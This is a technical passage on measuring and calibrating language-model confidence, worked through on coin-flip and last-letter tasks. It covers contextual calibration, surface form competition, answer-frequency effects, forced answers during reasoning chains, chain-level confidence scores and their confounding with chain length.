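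Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, measures the preference and divides it out. We replace the question with something that has no content, such as "N/A", keep the rest of the prompt, and read the probabilities again. With one two-example review prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being "Positive", when an unbiased model would give 50%. If $x_0$ is the prompt with the content removed and $q$ the renormalized probability, the corrected probability is

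$$q_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)=\frac{q(a \mid x)/q(a \mid x_0)}{\sum_{b\in A}q(b \mid x)/q(b \mid x_0)}$$

Here is the calculation for an invented coin question:

| | "yes" | "no" |
|---|---|---|
| With the coin question | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| With "N/A" in its place | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| First row divided by second | 0.857 | 1.333 |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the model's answer from "yes" to "no" because the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 on this question, less than the 0.70 it gives "yes" when there is no question. The correction subtracts ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85, from the log odds of "yes" on every question.

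Despite its name, contextual calibration doesn't match confidence to accuracy, as Zhao and colleagues note. An overconfident model with no preference between "yes" and "no" would be just as overconfident after the correction.

The gains varied widely by task. With four examples, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories into four topics rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it rose only from 58.7% to 60.4%. RTE is closer to the coin task because it has two possible answers and requires some reasoning. If the model fails to do that reasoning, removing its preference for one answer can't make up for it.

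The correction also depends on what replaces the question. On film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% when the replacement was "the", and 74.2% with "N/A". Averaging over "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string gave 79.0%. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that "N/A" is not always free of content. When a task asks whether two texts match and "N/A" stands in for both, the texts are identical, so the model is right to give "entailment" a higher probability.

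The coin task has a similar problem. Deleting only the people leaves "A coin is heads up. Is the coin still heads up?" The right answer to that question is "yes", so a high probability for "yes" is not evidence of a preference. Replacing the whole question with "N/A" is safer.

After a chain of thought, the correction changes the probability much less. If "yes" has a probability of 0.99 at the end of a chain, the same subtraction lowers it only to 0.977. A preference could still have affected the chain earlier, at "odd" or "even", where the probabilities may have been closer to each other.

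### Competition between wordings

A model that has correctly worked out that the coin shows tails can answer "no", "tails" or "it isn't", and each wording takes probability from the others. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In their example, GPT-3 is asked to name the most populous country in North America and gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.", which means the same as "USA".

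Adding up the probabilities of different spellings covers only the wordings we can list. Holtzman and colleagues avoid the need for a list by dividing the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short, neutral text $x_{\text{domain}}$, such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a reference text largely cancels out the effect of unusual wording, which lowers both probabilities. For "yes" and "no", this is the same division as in contextual calibration, but with a different reference text. With the largest GPT-3, this method raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another set of science questions.

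They used COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, to test whether competition was the cause. After "The bar closed because", the log-probability of "it was 3 AM" was about −16 and that of "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, so one good answer was about 55 times as likely as the other. They then reversed the order and scored "the bar closed" after each reason. The scored words were now always the same, so no wordings competed, and both log-probabilities were about −12.

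Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw probabilities do badly. The overall COPA results support this less clearly than the example does. Turning the sentences around made raw probabilities more accurate in only four of the eight models and less accurate in three. Dividing by the neutral probability raised accuracy in seven, so it probably also corrects for something else, such as a general preference for common phrases.

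According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, competition from other wordings can't have caused a wrong answer if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. In the earlier coin example, "yes" totaled 0.50, "no" 0.35 and everything else 0.15. The gap is also 0.15, so the example just fails this test, because the two answers would tie if all the rest were on " tails". At 0.55 and 0.35 it would pass, since the other 0.10 couldn't close a gap of 0.20. Passing only guarantees that the choice of answer wouldn't change, and the confidence could still be wrong by up to 0.10.

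Showing the options in the prompt usually makes competition negligible. When the same study listed the options and gave instruction-tuned models two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers. For the strongest models it tested, dividing by the neutral probability generally lowered accuracy. So with an instruction-tuned model on the coin task, it is better to ask for "yes" or "no" in the question than to correct the scores afterwards.

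The letter task has one right string, but a model can format it in several ways. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 wrote "eeeY" for "eeey" and put hyphens between the letters of another answer. For "yaah", we should also score "YAAH", "y-a-a-h" and "y a a h". Dividing by a neutral probability is risky here, because the probability of a random string after "the answer is:" is tiny and hard to estimate. A small error in that estimate could give a wrong string the highest score.

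### How common the answer is as text

A language model learns from ordinary text, so it tends to give common strings more probability than rare ones. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) uses Bayes' rule to explain why this should matter even when a task has exactly one right answer:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the question, and the second measures how common the output is. If the model judged the fit perfectly, every wrong output would have a first factor of zero and the second factor wouldn't matter. In practice, several outputs keep some probability, and the second factor favors the common ones. The paper uses this to describe the problem a model has to solve, without claiming that the network computes the two factors separately.

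The answer "yaah" shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the names favor "yaah" over "yeah" by 20 to 1, but "yeah" is 1,000 times as common in the relevant kind of text. The combined odds are 50 to 1 for "yeah", so the right answer, "yaah", has a probability of about 0.02. Random letter strings are a hard case because they are rare and often differ by one letter from something common. Both answers on the coin task are everyday words, so any difference in their frequency shows up as a preference for one label.

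*Embers of Autoregression* tested the idea with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but only 13% when it was a scrambled sentence with unlikely words. In one case, GPT-4 wrote "Prophetic Users" where the right answer had "Copyright Users".

The paper also found that the rarity of a task can affect accuracy. GPT-4 joined the first letters of words correctly 76% of the time and the second letters only 3% of the time. The answers were the same ordinary words, so their rarity can't explain the difference. Poor spelling can't explain it either, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly. Joining last letters is probably also less common than joining first letters, so the last-letter task combines an unusual operation with unusual answers.

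Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that models writing chains of thought are still sensitive to how probable the output is. Some of GPT-3.5's mistakes in Hu and colleagues' tests look like examples of this. In one chain, it built up "d", "dc" and "dcy" correctly, then wrote "dbye" instead of "dcye". In another, it listed "l", "t", "n" and "e" but joined them as "lten". These wrong strings contain the common words "bye" and "ten". Other mistakes only dropped a repeated letter, as in "ntr" for "nttr", and the published examples are too few to show how often each kind occurs.

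Hu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the final step, where an ordinary chain of thought joins all the letters at once. When GPT-3.5 followed a short program that added one letter at a time, its accuracy on twelve words rose from 2.8% to 75.6%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from joining many letters at once, though "dbye" appeared in the one-letter-at-a-time format.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the earlier tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. It used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters, so a task can be harder for a model even when accuracy barely differs.

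Today's best models are much stronger than o1-preview, so these accuracies are a poor guide to how they perform. When scores are near perfect, though, we can still do what the same researchers did and make the task harder. O1-preview sorted ordinary word lists about equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. On harder lists, in which every word began with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order. On the letter task, we could add names until the model starts making mistakes.

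A direct check is to use the same names in different orders. "James Kate Ethan Robert" gives "sent", while "Ethan Robert James Kate" gives "ntse". Both answers use the same letters, so if real words like "sent" get higher probabilities than their scrambled versions over many such pairs, the model is favoring common strings. We should also measure how often the model writes a real word when the right answer is a random string.

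There is no simple correction for this. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting the model run code, and in Hu and colleagues' tests a Python interpreter answered at least 99.4% of letter questions correctly at every length. But the program then produces the answer, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model's own token probabilities are a good measure of confidence.

### Two readings of the coin question

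"Flip a coin" usually means to toss it. Under that reading, nobody can know which side is up after a flip, so "unknown" is a sensible answer. Kojima and colleagues' note that "flip" here means "reverse" rules out this reading for a careful reader.

The note didn't always work on GPT-3.5. Hu and colleagues included it in their prompts, but in one chain the model correctly tracked the coin as heads up after two people left it alone, then concluded that the result was unknown after a third person flipped it. On another question, answered without a chain, the model said the result depended on how the last flip landed.

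The model's direct answers were right only 22.6% of the time with three people and 16.8% with five, far below chance. Replies such as "unknown" and "uncertain" could explain part of this, because they are wrong whether the coin is heads up or tails up. With eight worked examples, accuracy was at least 99.0%. The examples show what "flip" means as well as how to reason, so both may have raised accuracy.

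The word "still" can also mislead. In another chain, GPT-3.5 followed two flips correctly and found that the coin was heads up again. It then answered "no", on the grounds that the coin had not stayed heads up the whole time. The number of flips helps to separate the readings:

| Flips | "Flip" means turn over | "Flip" means toss | "Still" means the whole time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | yes |
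| 1 | no | unknown | no |
| 2 | yes | unknown | no |
| 3 | no | unknown | no |

If a model is confident with no flips but unsure after one, it may be unsure what "flip" means, because tracking one flip is easy. A model that does well with one and three flips but answers "no" after two may be misreading "still" to mean that the coin never turned over.

Ambiguity can lower a model's confidence even when the model tracks the coin perfectly. Suppose the model gives the reading of "flip" as "toss" a weight of 0.3 and splits that weight evenly between "yes" and "no". The right answer then gets 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, and the missing 0.15 reflects uncertainty about what the question means. If the model instead puts the 0.3 on "unknown", the right answer gets 0.70, but renormalizing over "yes" and "no" raises it to 1 and hides the uncertainty. Recording the probability of tokens that begin "unknown",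 "uncertain" or "it depends" would reveal that uncertainty.

Rewording the question can raise accuracy. In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rephrase and expand each question before answering it. Accuracy on coin questions rose from 74.55% to 99.09%, although the original questions already said that "flip" means "reverse". Deng and colleagues credit the clearer wording. But accuracy on last-letter questions with four names rose even more, from 21.36% to 86.82%, and those questions are hardly ambiguous. Rephrasing also lets the model write out steps, which probably explains some of the gain on coin questions.

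We can test the effect of wording alone by replacing "flips the coin" with "turns the coin over" and asking for a direct answer both times. If the right answer's probability rises from 0.85 to 0.99, the old wording probably caused most of the uncertainty. One rewording isn't enough to be sure, because it also changes the tokens and how familiar the sentence is.

### A set of control questions

A program that generates coin and letter questions can easily generate variants of each one. These four changes cover most of the influences above:

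| Change | Coin task | Letter task | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Turns the coin over" for "flips the coin" | "Write the final letter of each name in order" | The right answer keeps its probability |
| Swap the labels | "A" for heads and "B" for tails, then the reverse | "A" for "yaah" and "B" for "yahh", then the reverse | The probability moves with the answer |
| Reverse the start | The coin starts tails up | The names come in reverse order, giving "haay" | The right answer changes but its probability doesn't |
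| Remove the content | "N/A" for the question | "N/A" for the names | "Yes" and "no" are equally likely, and so are "yaah" and "yahh" |

Testing several paraphrases of a prompt is better than testing one, because wording can change accuracy. Deng and colleagues tried five wordings of their instruction to rephrase the question, and GPT-4's accuracy on last-letter questions with four names ranged from 75.45% to 86.82%.

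For the reversed start, both versions should ask "Is the coin heads up now?", because "still heads up" makes no sense for a coin that began tails up. This pair of questions can also measure a preference for "yes" without any "N/A" prompt. Suppose the model gives the right answer "no" a probability of 0.60 when the coin starts heads up, and the right answer "yes" 0.90 when it starts tails up. The log odds of "yes" are −0.41 and 2.20. If $e$ is the strength of the evidence from the flips and $b$ the preference for "yes", then

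$$b-e=-0.41 \qquad b+e=2.20$$

This gives $b=0.90$ and $e=1.30$. The preference alone would give "yes" a probability of 0.71. Without the preference, the right answer would have a probability of 0.79 in both versions. The calculation assumes that the model tracks the coin equally well from either starting side and that the preference adds the same amount to the log odds each time. Averaging over many pairs reduces noise, but it can't remove the error that arises if the model tracks the coin less well from one starting side.

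When the model reasons first, it has to write a new chain for every variant, because the old chain could contradict the new question.

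## Following confidence through the reasoning

The last token of a chain often repeats a conclusion from earlier in the text, so its probability can be close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The earlier tokens may be more useful. We can interrupt the chain after each step, ask for the answer and read its probability, or we can let the chain finish and combine the probabilities of all its tokens into one score. Both methods use several positions in the text, unlike layer agreement, which uses several layers of the network at one position.

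### Forcing an answer after each step

Here is a coin question in which three of four people flip, so the right answer is "no":

> A coin is heads up. Ana flips the coin. Ben flips the coin. Clara does not flip the coin. Dev flips the coin. Is the coin still heads up?

Suppose a model writes one sentence per person. After each sentence we cut the chain, add "So the answer is" and read the renormalized probability of "no" (these readings are invented):

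| Last sentence before the cut | Coin so far | Forced "no" |
|---|---|---|
| None | heads | 0.55 |
| Ana flips it, so it shows tails. | tails | 0.90 |
| Ben flips it, so it shows heads. | heads | 0.12 |
| Clara leaves it, so it shows heads. | heads | 0.10 |
| Dev flips it, so it shows tails. | tails | 0.99 |

After two people, the model gives the right answer, "no", a probability of only 0.12. The coin does show heads at that point, so "yes" is correct for the actions so far but wrong for the whole question. A model that could work out the last two actions internally would favor "no" on every row, but this one seems to base its answer on the latest written state.

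A model that tracks the coin perfectly but reports only the state so far would score 50% on the final answer until the last step, the same as a model that guesses. To tell them apart, we can compare each forced answer with both the state so far and the final answer. We can also use clearer prompts, such as "So far, the coin shows" and "After all four people, the coin shows".

On the letter task, a model interrupted after two of the four names might answer "ya", or it might try to complete "yaah". Each letter's probability is more informative than the product of all four. The first two letters should be nearly certain because the model's reasoning already contains them, while the probabilities of the last two show whether the model can get letters from names it hasn't yet worked through.

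### Chain-of-Probe

In *Chain-of-Probe*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) interrupted chains in this way on multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is (" after every sentence and read the probabilities of the option letters, taking the first reading before any reasoning. The software kept the stored computations for the chain and discarded those for the added words, so each interruption required processing only a few extra tokens.

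They describe a model as answering early if the same option is most likely at every reading. Llama 2 70B did this on 52% of MMLU questions and on 26% of questions in BBH, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. On MMLU, it was right 86% of the time when it answered early and 39% of the time when its most likely option changed. Models answered early mostly on easy questions, and chains that changed the answer corrected wrong answers more often than they spoiled right ones, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean the chains did harm.

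Early answering would tell us little on the coin task. With four people, a model that guessed afresh at each reading would give the same answer every time on 1 question in 16. A model that perfectly reported the coin's current state at each reading would do so only when nobody flipped the coin, which also happens on 1 question in 16.

Wang and colleagues also turned the readings into a score for choosing among chains. If $p_i$ is the probability of the chain's eventual answer at reading $i$, and there are $k$ readings after the first, the score is

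$$\text{CoPS}=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}p_i+\frac{p_k-p_0}{k}$$

The first term is the average confidence and the second is the average change per step. Across seven models and four sets of questions, choosing the highest-scoring of five chains was 0.7 points more accurate on average than taking a majority vote among them.

On the coin-flip task, the same score can favor a wrong chain. In the example above, the chain that ends in "no" scores 0.53 + 0.11 = 0.64. Suppose a second chain is identical until Dev, then gets his flip wrong and ends in "yes" with a probability of 0.99. Its readings for "yes" are 0.45, 0.10, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.99, so it scores 0.66 + 0.14 = 0.80. The wrong chain scores higher because the coin happened to show heads after both Ben and Clara.

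In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues looked for mistakes in reasoning chains that reached the right answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-4 flagged at least one error in 17% to 27% of such chains, depending on the model. In the examples they examined, the probability of the final answer often dropped sharply after a mistaken sentence. They trained a decision tree to spot flawed chains from this probability's highest value, lowest value and largest drop. Resampling until the tree classified a chain as sound gave fully correct reasoning on 75.5% of questions, compared with 62.0% for greedy decoding, and took about four samples per question.

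Of the flawed Llama 2 7B chains that the tree accepted, 90% were cases of early answering, in which the model had favored one option from start to finish, so there was no shift in confidence to reveal the error. On the coin task, confidence drops sharply even in an error-free chain whenever the coin turns away from its final state. The method also needs answers that fit in one token, which excludes most answers on the letter task.

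### When confidence rises for right and wrong answers alike

Welch and colleagues, who found that reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers too, interrupted Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning chains on MathVista at successive tokens and measured the probability of the eventual answer each time. The confidence curves for right and wrong answers stayed close together throughout. In one example, the model's confidence in 3 inches rose sharply as its reasoning settled on that figure, although the right answer was 2 inches. A rising curve therefore shows that a chain is converging on an answer, which may be wrong.

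Agreement between separate chains was a better guide. On the same dataset, Welch and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and used the majority's share as the confidence score. Reasoning raised this score's prediction rejection ratio from 0.345 to 0.684 but lowered the ratio for answer-token probabilities. Reasoning also reduced the score's calibration error in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that they could compare.

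Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, seem at first to find the opposite, that confidence during the chain does go with accuracy. They sampled six chains per question and ranked them by

$$\text{score}(r,y)=\log p(r \mid x)+\log p(y \mid x,r)$$

where the first term covers every token of the chain $r$ and the second covers the answer $y$. They then read the answer's probability after each sentence and counted "peaks", sentences where it exceeded a high threshold set from the correct chains for that problem. With Llama-3.1-8B, 14.8% of sentences were peaks in the top-ranked chains, which were right 53.3% of the time. In the bottom-ranked chains, 8.6% were peaks and accuracy was 44.2%.

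Length explains much of that difference. The bottom-ranked chains averaged 64.7 sentences and the top-ranked ones 16.4. The longer chains contained more peaks in total, 2.47 against 1.88, and the same was true of four of the five models. The ranking also favors short chains, since every extra token lowers $\log p(r \mid x)$. The peak rate is therefore weak evidence that confidence develops differently in right and wrong chains.

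### An answer the model would not have given yet

An obvious objection to forced answers is that a model would hardly ever write "So the answer is" after covering only two of the four people. If it gives "So" a probability of 0.01 at that point, the reading describes at most one chain in a hundred. In ordinary text, those words come after the working is finished, so a good text predictor should treat the latest state as the final one. The 0.12 in the coin example is a real next-token probability, but it is conditioned on text that we partly wrote.

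Changing the wording of the instruction that asks for the answer is a useful but limited check. When Leang and colleagues tried five versions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, stayed between 54.0% and 54.6%. But they used finished chains of reasoning, where the model was about to answer anyway, and answers from chains interrupted midway could be more sensitive to wording. Solved examples that stop partway and answer the whole question would at least show the model what the interruption means.

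Alternatively, we can cut the chain at the same place, let the model finish it many times, and count the final answers. This estimates the probability of each answer over all chains that begin with the same text, which can differ greatly from the forced reading. Suppose the model makes an error on 5% of coin steps. After two correct steps, with two to go, a continuation ends at the right answer with probability (1 + 0.9²)/2 = 0.905, while the forced reading for the same answer is 0.12.

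Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters showed a similar gap on simple arithmetic questions with three options. Even 60% to 80% of the way through a chain, their forced answers were barely more accurate than at the start, and they improved only near the end, when the result appeared in the chain. Sampled continuations usually reached the same answer as the original chain even when it was cut early, except in the smallest model. A forced answer therefore measures what the model can conclude from the text so far, while continuations show which answer it is likely to reach if it keeps reasoning. Forced answers take much less compute, but only continuations estimate the chance that the model will finish correctly.

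The smaller Qwen1.5 models also favored particular option letters, sometimes different ones at different points in the chain. A change in forced confidence can therefore come from where the chain is cut. Swapping the option labels, as in the control questions that test for a preference between answers, would reveal this effect.

### Scoring the whole chain

The second approach leaves the chain alone. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, start with a confidence score for each position, computed from the $k$ likeliest tokens there:

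$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

$P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token at position $i$. The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens then have very little, and their negative logarithms are large and raise the average. With $k=3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.001 give a score of 3.84, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.24. The score doesn't depend on which token the model chose.

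The score $C_i$ depends heavily on tokens the model would almost never write. With $k=20$, a common setting, lowering the twentieth probability from one in a million to one in a billion raises $C_i$ by 0.35. Going from an even split between "odd" and "even" to 0.99 and 0.01, with everything else unchanged, raises it by only 0.16. The score can therefore change a great deal while the probabilities of "odd" and "even" stay the same, and it isn't the probability that the answer is right.

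Fu and colleagues combine the token scores in several ways. Their groups are overlapping windows of consecutive tokens, 2,048 in most of the experiments:

| Score for the chain | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | Mean of $C_i$ over the whole chain |
| Lowest group confidence | Lowest mean in any window |
| Bottom-10% group confidence | Mean of the lowest tenth of the window means |
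| Tail confidence | Mean of $C_i$ over the last 2,048 tokens |

The last three are meant to catch a weak stretch that a long, confident chain would hide in its average. The score then weights the chain's vote, and a filter can first discard the chains with low scores. These are some of the results with 512 chains per problem. AIME and HMMT are mathematics contests, and DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output:

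| Model and contest | One chain (%) | Plain vote (%) | Vote weighted by average confidence (%) | Weighted vote, top 10% by tail confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting the chains by their average confidence barely changed the result, so the gains came from filtering out the less confident ones. When only the top 10% are kept, about 51 of 512 chains, their answer can replace the one most chains gave. This raised DeepSeek-8B's score on HMMT by 14 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by four, because some of its most confident chains were wrong. Keeping the top 90% was safer but usually improved scores only slightly.

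The lowest group confidence can also save computation. Fu and colleagues generated 16 complete chains for each problem, used them to set a confidence threshold, and stopped any later chain as soon as a window's confidence fell below it. They also stopped sampling once 95% of the weighted vote agreed. On AIME 2025, the stricter version cut GPT-OSS-120B's tokens by 84.7% and scored 97.9%, versus 97.1% for the full vote. The 99.9% in the table came from filtering complete chains, without that saving.

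### Confidence or chain length

Shorter chains are often more accurate, so a score that favors them can look like a measure of confidence. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, checked this with 8,000 chains from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems from MATH500 and GSM8K. The AUC here compares right and wrong chains for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't affect it:

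| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of chain length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the length and kept only the part of the score the line couldn't predict. That part was no better than chance on either dataset.

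The lowest window average tends to fall as a chain gets longer because a longer chain has more windows. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would remove most of this effect if confidence varied independently from token to token, but it drifts slowly, so some windows average well below others. Mallappa confirmed this within single chains. On MATH500, extending the part examined from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens lowered the minimum by 0.74. Shuffling the same tokens, which removes the slow drift, reduced the drop to 0.15.

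Stopping chains early didn't help this model either. With half the compute of a full vote on MATH500, sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy, while the best confidence-based rule gave 88.4%. The test used one small model and fairly easy problems, and only 31 of the 200 MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Mallappa doesn't claim that filtering fails for larger models on harder contests, where Fu's team found their gains. But we can't credit those gains to confidence without first comparing it with chain length.

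Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, train a small neural network to predict whether a chain is right from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model's token scores, without seeing the chain's text. The network separated right from wrong chains better than tail confidence did, and windows near the end of a chain were generally the most useful. With 128 chains per question, weighting the votes by the network's predictions raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K and from 81.7% to 82.4% on science and maths questions from MMLU, a gain of about two questions out of 300 on each test. Keeping only the top 10% of chains by tail confidence lowered the MMLU score to 74.7%, so the strict filter that worked well with 512 chains per problem can fail badly elsewhere.

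The study doesn't compare the network with chain length as a predictor. The network's input held the last 2,048 token scores, with padding for shorter chains, so it may have learned something about length from the padding. The late signal is more interesting here because Prabhudesai and colleagues also found the last part of a response the most useful.

### Likely chains and likely questions

Whole-chain scores can also mislead if we mix questions of different difficulty. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared the log-probability of a response with its correctness for models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on six benchmarks. Across questions in one benchmark, more probable responses were usually correct more often, especially on MATH500. But among 32 responses to the same question, the correlations between probability and correctness were spread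 about evenly around zero. MATH500 was the only benchmark where they were positive on average.

A chain's probability can predict correctness across a whole test without helping to choose between chains for the same question. In a test that mixes coin questions about four people with questions about fifty, the chains about four people are shorter, so they have higher probabilities, and they are also right more often. Probability would then predict correctness because it reflects the difficulty of the question, even if it were useless for choosing between two chains about the same fifty people. This fits the voting results, in which weighting votes by probability often did worse than counting them equally.

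The results from Leang and colleagues are harder to fit into this picture, because their score does choose among chains for the same question. It beat a plain vote in most comparisons, including by 13 points on AIME 2024 with a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which is four problems out of 30. They also divided Llama-3.1-8B's chains on MATH500 at the median of each term and found these accuracies:

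| | Low answer probability | High answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Low chain probability | 31.6% | 39.0% |
| High chain probability | 62.2% | 71.7% |

The chain term makes a difference of more than 30 points, while the answer term makes a difference of less than 10. But these chains come from different questions, so the table mostly repeats the pattern that Zenn and Geiping found across a benchmark. The two studies overlap most closely on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B and reasoning mode off, where the score reached 73.7%, compared with 73.0% for a plain vote among six chains.

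A version of PiCSAR that divides the chain's log-probability by its length did better in half of 40 comparisons, so length doesn't fully explain PiCSAR's gains. But some of the baselines were weak. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, for example, the plain vote scored 46.3%, less than a single greedy chain.

Leang and colleagues also had a different model compute the answer term, and accuracy hardly changed even when that model was much smaller. They conclude that the term measures how well the reasoning supports the answer, whichever model computes it. That would fit the evidence of copying, because any competent model can copy a conclusion stated in the reasoning. But the chain term is usually so much larger than the answer term that replacing the answer term may have had little effect on the ranking anyway.

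### Adapting the scores to short chains

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. The chain-length audit used only maths problems, and Fu's team used four maths contests and one set of science questions. Only Zenn and Geiping tested a much wider range, adding code, medicine and instruction-following. None of these studies tested coin flips or last letters. The formulas work for any text, but the window sizes and thresholds don't transfer to other tasks.

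A short coin chain is about 50 tokens long, so it fits into a single 2,048-token window. The lowest-group, bottom-10% and tail confidence then all equal the average confidence, which can barely change when confidence is low at the one token that matters. If 49 tokens have a confidence of 10 and the word "odd" has 3, the average is 9.86. A five-token window around "odd" averages 8.6, which is easier to notice, but confidence in windows that short also drops around connecting words with many substitutes.

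Confidence is simpler to follow on these tasks because we know which tokens carry the state. We can read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" after each person's turn, or of each letter as the model lists it, and ignore the other tokens. On maths problems, researchers average over thousands of tokens, partly because they don't know in advance where the important choices are.

Chain length also needs different treatment. For one question in a fixed format, most chains have nearly the same number of tokens, so the effect that Mallappa found should be small. An unusual length may even indicate an error, since skipping Clara makes a chain too short and listing her twice makes it too long. We should compare every confidence score with chain length, separately for each number of people or names.

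### Finding the tokens that change the answer

Strictly, a forking token is one whose choice changes the final answer. High entropy alone doesn't identify a forking token, as the earlier example of "So" and "Therefore" showed, so we have to resample to find one.

Take a position $t$ in a chain and a plausible token $w$ that could go there. We keep the chain up to $t$, insert $w$, let the model write the rest many times, and count the final answers. This estimates

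$$O_t(a \mid w)=P_{\text{all}}(a \mid x,r_{<t},w)$$

the probability of ending at answer $a$ after choosing $w$. Repeating this for the other plausible tokens at $t$ shows whether the choice matters. Here are two positions in an invented coin chain whose right answer is "no":

| Choice | Probability of choosing it | Chance of ending at "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| "Therefore" | 0.40 | 0.84 |
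| "odd" | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| "even" | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The first choice has an entropy of 0.97 bits but doesn't affect the answer. The second has an entropy of only 0.61 bits but largely determines the answer, which is "no" with probability 0.98 after the more likely option and 0.03 after the other. Before the second choice, the chance of ending at "no" is therefore 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.03, or 0.84.

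Testing two alternatives at each of 50 token positions, with 30 continuations per alternative, takes 3,000 continuations, and each estimate still has a standard error of up to 0.09. It takes fewer continuations to resample after each sentence first, find where the answers change, and test individual tokens only there. The Qwen1.5 chains that went wrong show why this should work. In the larger models, many continuations from early cuts still reached the right answer, while continuations from late cuts rarely did, so the mistake lay somewhere in between.

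Forks near the start of a long coin chain are much harder to detect. With a 5% error rate per step and $m$ steps remaining, the earlier coin formula implies that a wrong state lowers the chance of a right answer by $0.9^m$. On the letter task, a wrong letter rules out the right answer, so the loss is $0.95^m$:

| Steps remaining | Effect of one error on coins | Effect of one error on letters |
|---|---|---|
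| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

With twenty people still to go, writing "heads" instead of "tails" changes the chance of a right answer by only 12 percentage points, because later errors are likely to change the result anyway. Thirty continuations per choice are too few to detect that difference reliably, even though the written state is wrong. A program that tracks the coin can check each written state exactly, so on these tasks resampling is most useful for measuring how much a known error matters.

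## Whether token probabilities are beliefs

All the scores so far measure what a model is likely to write. Calling them confidence suggests that the model also believes its answer to some degree. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. For example, someone with a credence of 0.9 that the coin shows tails is fairly sure that it does. A token probability is about which word follows a text, not whether a claim is true, so treating it as a credence requires an argument.

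### Three probabilities about a coin

Coins make it easy to confuse three different probabilities:

| Probability | Example | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Of writing "heads" | 0.999 after "Flip a fair coin" | How often the model writes "heads" there |
| That a tracked coin shows heads | Near 0 after three people have turned it over | The coin's actual state |
| That a fair coin lands heads | 0.5 | How often fair coins land heads |

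A model can be right about the chance of heads and still write "heads" nearly every time. Similarly, a person who knows the odds are even might always say "heads" when asked to name a random side of a coin.

In *Certain but not Probable?*, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat each flipped an imaginary coin five times, and five more times with a prompt that specified a fair coin. All 20 answers were "heads", and both models gave that answer an average probability of at least 0.998 even for the fair coin. Both also rolled a 4 every time on a six-sided die. The models are poor random number generators, but the prompt asked for a result, not the odds, so these answers aren't evidence that the models believe fair coins always land heads. Li, Wu and colleagues, who studied predictions about a coin of unknown bias, cite several studies in which models could describe a distribution but couldn't sample from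 it.

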